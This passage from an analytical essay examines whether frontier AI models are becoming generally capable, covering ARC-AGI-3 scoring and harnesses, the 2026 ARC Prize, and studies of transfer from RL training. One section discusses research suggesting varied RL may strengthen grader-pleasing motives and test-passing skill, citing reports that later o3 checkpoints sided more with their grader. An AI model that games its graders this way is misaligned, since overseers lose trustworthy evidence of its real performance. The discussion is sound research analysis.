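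By 2024, changing the names and numbers in a problem made almost no difference to GPT-4o's scores. Adding irrelevant remarks still lowered scores, but the drop was about half as large for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. An agent that can write and run a program now has little trouble with long sequences of moves. The base-nine result comes from a 2023 model, so it is poor evidence about current models. Games in which a player has to follow invented rules through hundreds of moves are much better evidence, because they combine both difficulties.

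### Three generations of ARC puzzles

Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a system learns, rather than what it already knows. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, now runs them. The first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, the grids have green lines on a black background, and every area the lines enclose turns yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average.

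ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. For example, a key at the top of the grid might show shapes with one, two and three holes, each in a different colour. The solver has to realise that this is a key, count the holes in each shape below and colour the shape to match. People take about five minutes.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. In a public game called ls20, the keys move a block through a maze. Players have to discover that stepping on a certain tile changes a pattern in the corner of the screen, and that the exit opens only when this pattern matches the one shown at the exit. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels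 combine the rules learned in earlier ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep the games new. They avoided numbers, letters, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", so players need little beyond a basic sense of objects, shapes, physics and other agents. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also required that random play solve a level less than once in 10,000 tries, but allowed some leniency for the first level. In the game ls20, random play solves the first level about once in 355 tries.

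Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses these to test commercial models through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 fully private for the annual competition. The foundation designed the private games to be harder than the public ones and to have different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

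### How the games are scored

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player takes. For each level, let $h$ be the number of actions taken by the middle finisher among the people who completed it, and $a$ the number taken by the model. The level's score is

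$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. (The foundation's explanation caps the level score itself at 115%, which doesn't quite match the formula.) Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth. It scores $(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 \times 0.25)/15$, or about 47%.

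Thinking doesn't lower a model's score under this rule, because only moves in the game count as actions. The foundation stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using as many actions as allowed, would score about 0.27%. The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% when the test came out, so they made very little progress through the games.

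The squaring makes the scale hard to read. A score of 63% could mean that a model finished everything with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline on most levels and failed some of the last ones.

The average person doesn't score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the ARC Prize Foundation's recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

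### The scores so far

Base models did poorly on the first version of the ARC-AGI test, as the fifth section described. An early version of o3 later scored 76%, and it reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the test's public puzzles.

After that success, o3 did poorly on the next test, ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the released version got about 3%. The average person got 60%. The comparison with o3's 2024 result isn't exact, because the released model differed from the one tested then. When given more computation, o3 ran out of time or failed to answer on most puzzles. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

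Models improved faster on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, which both came out soon after the test. The table gives later scores on the semi-private games, in two columns because ARC Prize ran some models with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and instructions.

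| Model | Date | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79–81% | |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, provides the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz reported 79% in November. Either figure would be the highest on the standard harness.

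GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But it cost much more than a person. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 a game.

### Why the harness matters so much

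The standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. The model sees a record of its moves and any notes it chose to write, then picks its next action. The harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move. In the version that OpenAI examined in July, it also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame of a game has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about forty frames.

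OpenAI found that this explained much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance. The model had to work out the game again on every turn, without access to the plans behind its earlier moves. OpenAI then changed two settings, so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and old material was summarised instead of deleted, which is called compaction. Without any retraining, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

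The Provider Adapter, the foundation's adapted harness for GPT-6 Astra, does the same two things. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks, mattered much less with the adapter. On the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum lifted Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at maximum. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% even with the effort set to none. Thinking longer helps a model that has to rediscover the game on each turn, but it adds almost nothing when the model can build on its earlier work.

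But Constantin's headline goes too far. The adapter only preserves conclusions the model reached itself and contains no advice about the games, and human players also remember their thoughts between moves. The standard harness is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, but the adapted one gives a better idea of what a system can do in practice. Constantin is right that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still an enormous rise in about two months.

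Chollet makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that this makes comparisons between companies less equal, but thinks that is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

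Other harnesses have contributed much more of the solution. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Its developers report that it scored about 99% on the public games with Claude models. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a second model or setting and kept the better result, which inflates the total. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

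Such results are hard to interpret because people who have seen the games can build their own insight into the harness. The foundation illustrates this with a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also reports that researchers at Duke University built a harness with three public games in mind. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but stayed at 0% on a different one. A high score with a harness on one set of games therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

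Even small design choices can affect an agent's performance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) investigates why an agent built for ARC-AGI-3 can beat a general one when both have the same information. Two main differences are that the specialised agent groups its observations by level and attempt, and has a fixed policy for restarting a level.

Researchers also disagree about what held the earlier models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the obstacle is perception more than planning, because a model receives the picture as a long list of numbers. The foundation replies in effect that perception can't be the limit if the same model, given the same numbers, can solve a game with the right strategy. That argument works for the games the model solved with the Duke harness, but perception could still be the problem in the others.

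### Astra's symbolic notes

ARC Prize reviewed Astra's attempts and found that it often turned a game into a compact symbolic model. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning its moves. In July, two months before Astra did this without a special harness, Zeng and colleagues had needed one to make models do something similar. ARC Prize had predicted in March that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would become part of the models themselves, as had already happened with chain of thought.

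A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. The small models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments wrote correct steps and then gave wrong answers. But on the standard harness, only Astra's notes and the record of its moves carried over from one turn to the next, and it still scored 62.7%. The notes very likely contributed to that score.

Marcus regarded this finding as a vindication. In "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), quoted by gleem in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called the model "pretty impressive" and noted that several reports suggested a genuine advance. He has argued for nearly a decade, often against fierce opposition, that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and an OpenAI product was now explicitly building them during some of its most impressive work.

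The finding gives some support to Marcus's view that intelligence requires symbols. If symbols were a distraction, as some of his opponents believed, a model trained for success would have had little reason to produce them. But Marcus also doubted that deep learning would develop them by itself. Unless OpenAI built a separate symbolic component into Astra, the finding suggests that training can lead a neural network to create the symbols it needs, which would weaken the claim that the architecture rules out intelligence.

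Marcus did not accept the larger conclusions that others drew. When Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, posted on September 6 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "has arrived", Marcus answered that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester thinks Huang's claim was closer to marketing than measurement, but also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because some requirements in one of his bets look more like superintelligence than AGI.

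### The 2026 competition

The annual ARC Prize competition runs entries offline, with limited hardware, on puzzles their developers have never seen. This removes the usual doubts about leaked test puzzles and heavy computing. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, achieved the 2026 score, and three other teams passed 85%. The winning entry on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

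The winning methods on ARC-AGI have changed repeatedly. In 2020 the best entry searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In 2024 test-time training raised the score to 53.5%. NVIDIA's winning team in 2025 generated artificial puzzles, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them and adjusted it again during the test. ARC Prize put the cost at $0.20 a puzzle.

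At least one of the top-ranked systems in 2026 worked much more like a programmer. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built the system from an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a few graphics processors. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts. The system scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards.

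Frieder's system does not train on the test games. During a game, the agent learns only through its context and files, so its parameters stay fixed, as in Astra's case. But one selected entry in each track used parameters that RL had adjusted beforehand. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than any single one.

Alexis Fox and colleagues, who had earlier built the Duke harness, won the first prize for papers. Their method lets a model use code to search a complete record of what it saw and did. This further suggests that memory was a large part of what earlier agents lacked.

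### Learning a new skill or practising an old one

The models may have worked out the rules and goals of games they had never seen, and won in about as few moves as people do. Chollet designed the tests to support this interpretation. Or developers may have trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles and games, and used massive computation to cover the rest.

The foundation itself makes a strong case that models have trained on puzzles similar to those in the older tests. In its March paper, it argues that a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. Puzzles in the private set may then be strictly new but very similar to ones from training. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly referred to the number 3 as green while solving a puzzle, though the prompt didn't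 mention ARC or its colour scheme. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* adds that, according to the AI company Poetiq, many models do much worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones.

A result from the 2026 competition also suggests that at least a third of ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require general intelligence. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is twelve times o3's score in 2025, from a network that is tiny by comparison and surely has no general intelligence.

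ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for, because the private games differ so much from the public ones. Developers could still have generated thousands of games in the same general style, and outsiders can't check whether they did. Chollet said in March that a leading model would probably master the test in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it. It took about six months, and he said progress had been roughly twice as fast as he expected.

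Heavy computation is a weaker explanation. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, so long deliberation can't explain the result. Nor did it try moves at random until something worked, which would have severely lowered its score. This doesn't rule out computation during training, and there was certainly a great deal of that. By Chollet's ratio, which counts all past experience, Astra may still be a very inefficient learner. But by the definition of generality in the first section, which counts only experience of the new task, it learned these games about as efficiently as the people who tested them.

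Astra's results also challenge a claim the foundation made when it launched the test. It argued that reasoning models can automate a domain only if their base model knows enough about it and the domain provides an exact way to check answers. In its view, this makes their reasoning depend on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning does not. The games were meant to require almost no knowledge and to give almost no feedback except whether a level has ended. Six months after the launch, a model had mastered them. Either the foundation underestimated how well models can reason beyond what they know, or developers had given them relevant practice in the meantime.

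Models have reached high scores sooner on each new version of ARC-AGI. About five years passed between the release of ARC-AGI-1 and o3's high score. High scores took at most twenty months on ARC-AGI-2 and about six months on ARC-AGI-3. Models getting better at learning would explain this trend, but so would companies getting better at preparing for tests.

The narrow coverage claim looks doubtful here, because the designers worked hard to ensure that no private game closely resembled a public one, and the models succeeded anyway. A weaker version is still possible, in which training on many small games taught a general skill of working out small games. That would be a real gain in generality, like the one Raventós and colleagues' networks made after seeing enough regression tasks. But it would only reach the fifth rung of the second section's ladder, new rules, and not the sixth, new domains,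 because every ARC-AGI-3 game is still a turn-based puzzle on a 64-by-64 grid.

### What remains after the game

People usually get better at such games as they play more of them. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether models do too, because each game starts from nothing. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1. Each rule came back several times with a new grid, often after a long gap. Models were penalized for every wrong answer and every example they requested, so a model that learned from earlier puzzles would be penalized less on later ones. The researchers then froze each system and tested it on 100 new grids with the old rules and 100 puzzles with rules that weren't in the stream.

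Notes helped with the old rules if the researchers told the model how to keep notes. When told to save one program for each rule, GLM-5.3 Flash cut its costs on the old rules by 74%. On new rules, which the saved programs could not solve, it cut its costs by 7%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Changing the parameters worked better. Lenton and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate the moves that GLM-5.3 Flash would make in the same situations. Its costs on new rules fell by 29% (interval 23% to 35%). The system improved further on new rules when it learned from two or four streams at once, which gave it more varied puzzles.

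This is a small version of the comparison that the fifth section proposed, between a model that only keeps notes and one that also updates its parameters. It supports the view that frozen parameters are a handicap, at least for models of this size. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the smaller model learned from a stronger teacher and may have absorbed some of the teacher's existing skill. When the teacher wrote notes for the smaller model instead, they didn't measurably help with new rules, so the advantage can't have come from the teacher alone. A leading model might write more general notes, about how to approach an unfamiliar puzzle and not just how to solve a particular one. Running the same stream with models of increasing size would show whether it does.

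Faisal reports that the foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and, unlike the earlier tests, targets what its designers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. Scores at launch will also be clearer evidence than any so far, because developers will have had no chance to practise on the format. Models that had mostly learned to take ARC tests should score near zero again, as models did in March 2026. If models score well above zero, preparation for the test can't explain the result.

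## Does training in one field improve performance in others?

If the coverage claim is right that success on new tasks grows only because training includes more kinds of task, then training a model on mathematics alone shouldn't make it better at programming, planning or medicine. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't test this prediction, because all its games are of one broad type.

A sound test trains a model in only one field and measures its performance in another field before and after. It also has to check what the model could already do in the second field, because pretraining text covers almost every subject. Training in mathematics might only bring out a latent ability in chemistry, meaning one the model already had from pretraining. The training could do this just by teaching the model to reason before it answers, or to put its answer where the marking program can read it.

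### New rules for a familiar task

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model a little SFT, then trained one copy with RL and another with more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 by arithmetic from four cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new rule. With a queen, a 3, a 5 and a 6, for example, the training rule allows 10 + 3 + 5 + 6, but the test rule requires something like 12 + (5 − 3) × 6. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and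 "right". In separate runs with images, the researchers kept the rules the same and changed either the city or the colour of the cards.

| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Card colour, from black to red | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City, from New York to others | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

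The scores for direction words count individual steps, not whole routes. Under every change, RL improved performance and imitation reduced it. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept giving compass directions when the test accepted only left and right. It can't mean that the model had never learned to navigate, and imitation had probably overwritten an ability the model started with.

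The gain from RL on the new card values was also small, and it depended on how many tries the model had at each hand. RL raised the score by only 0.48 percentage points with one try, but by 5.99 points with ten tries and checker feedback after each, for the same training computation. RL failed without some fine-tuning first, because the untuned model rambled and produced nothing the checker could reward. It also failed when the model had already spent too long imitating the old rule. Because the tasks otherwise stayed the same, the study tests transfer to new rules and examples within a field, not between fields.

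### From mathematics to other fields

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested transfer between less closely related fields, using over 20 open-weight models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields. Across model sizes and families, models trained with RL transferred more of their gains than models trained by imitation.

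Because these models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model. Another received only a reward for reaching the right final answer. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

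| Kind of test | Base model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 as the RL model's average on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Training on mathematics raised the RL model's average on other reasoning tests by about 21 points, which appears to contradict the coverage claim, but most of that rise came from one planning test. On that test, the base model scored 10.7%, the RL model 65.4% and the imitation model 68.6%. The large gain under both methods suggests that the base model often failed to give its answer in the required form. Without the planning test, the average gain was 9.5 points for RL and 0.9 for imitation. The RL model gained 15 points on graduate-level science questions and 11 on programming,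 but less than 3 on a medical exam, which probably depends more on knowing facts.

Huan and colleagues also summarise transfer in an index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index is a poor guide because a very small gain in mathematics can produce a high score. This is largely why a third copy, which imitated solutions written without long reasoning, scores 741.5 on the index for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for the RL copy.

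RL also changed the model less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, RL moved the model's internal activity less than half as far from the base model's as imitation did. The words RL made more likely were mostly logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Huan and colleagues conclude that RL strengthens reasoning while leaving general knowledge intact. The same evidence could also mean that RL taught the model very little and mostly changed how readily it used what it already knew.

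### Was the ability already there?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this less flattering explanation with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

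| Attempts per problem ($k$) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

RL seems to have made the model over seven times better when it gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solves nearly everything and the RL model solves only half. RL has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve, but the model can no longer solve the other one.

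Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. RL-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at $k = 128$. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

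With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school word problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's success.

A model can have more ability than it normally shows. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2026) used RL to improve mathematical reasoning in many languages without giving the model any correct answers. The model translated 1,000 English questions itself, and the more often it gave the same answer to a question across all the languages, the higher the reward for that answer. If 60% of its answers were 42 and 5% were 24, an answer of 42 earned $\ln 0.60 = -0.5$ and 24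 earned $\ln 0.05 = -3.0$. The average score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 55% to 77%. Scores in languages left out of the training rose by up to 18.2% on average, and scores on multilingual science questions rose by 4.7%.

This is real transfer between languages and, to a lesser degree, between subjects. But the only training signal was the model's own majority answer, so it can't have learned much new mathematics. Scores also remained lower in the languages where the base model was weak. Its Swahili score rose only from 40% to 50%, while its German score rose from 62% to 89%.

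*Neural Thickets* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that many parameter settings close to a pretrained model's are expert at one task or another. Its training method makes random changes to the parameters, keeps the ones that help, and combines the answers of the resulting models. If random changes are enough to make the pretrained model an expert at a task, it was already close to being one.

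### Why plain RL gets stuck, and how to free it

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, explain why ordinary RL has trouble reaching new problems. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

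$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure has one of about −0.4, so training strongly favours the successful method. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from exactly the problems that lie beyond its reach.

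Cai and colleagues added a small amount of outside help to RL. They gave five models 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of their ability, then selected 20 problems near that limit and had a stronger model write worked solutions. Each model learned from these solutions before returning to ordinary RL, and the cycle ran three times. On three mathematics tests, plain RL lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while RL with this help raised it by 9.8. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found isn't fixed, but here the missing ideas came from a stronger model.

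Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA had already argued in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can move the limit without such help if it runs long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the original failed however many attempts it made, including a kind of puzzle that was not in the RL training. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at large $k$ did not improve, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The original model had also learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, so it may have had more to draw on than an ordinary base model.

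Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can let a model complete new tasks, because gains on single steps compound over a long job. If RL raises a model's success on each of ten steps from 10% to 90%, its chance of finishing the job rises from one in ten billion to 35%, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step. Pass@k on short exam problems can't measure this effect.

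Huan and colleagues' result therefore has two possible explanations. Mathematics training may have taught their model something that also helps in science and programming, or it may have brought out what the model had learned about those fields in pretraining. It would help to measure a base model's pass@256 in programming, train the model on mathematics alone, and measure again. If the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, the second explanation would be much weaker.

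### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Developers no longer train on one field at a time. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current RL uses about a million environments, each a set of tasks with its own checker. The range of tasks matters in small models, as the variety threshold for regression showed, and some theory now suggests why it might matter in RL.

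*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait could be a habit, such as checking one's arithmetic, or a motive, such as pleasing the grader. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

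A much simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose a model gets $N$ training updates, spread evenly over $m$ environments. Each environment has a special trick that works nowhere else, and each update there strengthens the trick by $h$. A general strategy works in all of them but gains a smaller amount $g$ per update. Let $s$ be the fraction of that gain that carries over to each of the other environments. By the end of training, the strength of each in a given environment is

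$$\text{trick: } \frac{N}{m}\,h, \qquad \text{general strategy: } \frac{N}{m}\,g\,\bigl[1 + s(m-1)\bigr].$$

The general strategy wins if $1 + s(m-1) > h/g$. If the trick gains five times as much per update and everything carries over ($s = 1$), the general strategy wins once there are more than 5 environments. If only a tenth carries over, it takes more than 41. If nothing carries over, the number of environments makes no difference. The prediction therefore depends on how much carries over, which the experiments on transfer are meant to measure.

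The same reasoning applies to both useful skills and unwanted motives. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes a related model in which rewarding a behaviour makes it more skilful and strengthens the motive behind it, and both the skill and the motive spread more to similar domains. Breaking a problem into parts, testing an idea on a small case, and working out what the grader will accept would all help a model earn reward in almost any environment. Varied training could therefore make a model more general partly by making it better at passing tests. Its scores would rise in many fields at once, but it might do much worse on work that nobody grades.

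The evidence that such traits spread is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of o3 from later in an RL run sided more with their grader than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated an OpenAI result in which RL on realistic scenarios made a model more truthful and more willing to accept correction. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement extended to fields left out of training. With other models the results were much weaker, possibly because newer models had less room to improve or needed better training data.

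### The common factor in benchmark scores

Another argument for general ability is that, among finished language models, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The ECI relies on this pattern. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in children's performance across school subjects and proposed that a general factor lay behind it.

To extract the common factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that each has the same average and spread. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. Its share of the total variation shows how well one number can summarise a model. If every pair among $n$ benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

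$$\frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}.$$

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, it is 73%.

In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores of a large collection of open models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. You can therefore predict a model's other scores quite well from its results on a few standard benchmarks.

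This could mean that the models have a general ability that helps with everything, but the same numbers could also arise without any transfer. Suppose developers improve each skill separately, with its own data, and every skill gets better from year to year and as budgets grow. Suppose also that this shared trend accounts for 80% of the variation in each of ten benchmarks, and that the remaining variation is unrelated across benchmarks. Then every pair has a correlation of 0.8, and the common factor accounts for 82% of the total variation, even though no skill has helped any other.

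Developers improve many skills at once. Lambert describes a recent method in which they train a separate specialist model for each domain, then use all the specialists to train a single model. A model trained this way would score well in all of those domains whether or not training in one had helped with another.

Comparing models of the same age and budget would remove much of the shared trend, but only experiments that change one kind of training at a time can remove the rest. Huan and colleagues' single comparison is therefore better evidence of transfer than a very high correlation across hundreds of models.

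### Uneven abilities

A model can be much better at some jobs than at others within the same profession, a pattern that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls a "jagged frontier". According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without human help at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but at only 25% of attempts to write inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If general ability were all that mattered, one might expect these rates to be about equal.

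This gap could come from patchy training or from a difference in difficulty. A model with a single general ability would still score lower on harder tasks, and writing fast, reliable serving code is probably harder than watching a training run. The gap would count against general ability only if the order of difficulty differed between models, with one better at monitoring and another at serving code. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a modest pattern of this kind in 2025. After the common factor, the next component in benchmark scores separated models that were good at working as agents from those that were good at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness", after the models that scored highest on it.

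OpenAI's agents have also improved on longer tasks. EconoTimes gives these estimates of how often they finished research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones, a large gain in seven months. But OpenAI can train its agents on AI research as well as test them on it, so the gain doesn't show whether training in other fields helped. The agents still fall well short of replacing the researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

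A general model can also do work that used to need a specialised one. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually do this with models trained on protein sequences and structures. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in Nature.

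An arbitrary protein would almost never bind to a chosen target, so 11% is far above chance. The result is evidence against the idea that such work needs an architecture built for biology. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because specialised models helped GPT-6.2 supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and GPT-6.2's training text very likely included a great deal about proteins and how to design them. To measure how much training in other fields contributed, OpenAI could compare GPT-6.2 with a model trained on the same biology text but much less mathematics and programming. If that model's designs bound about as often, the coverage claim would explain the result well enough.

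## What do AI discoveries in mathematics and science show?

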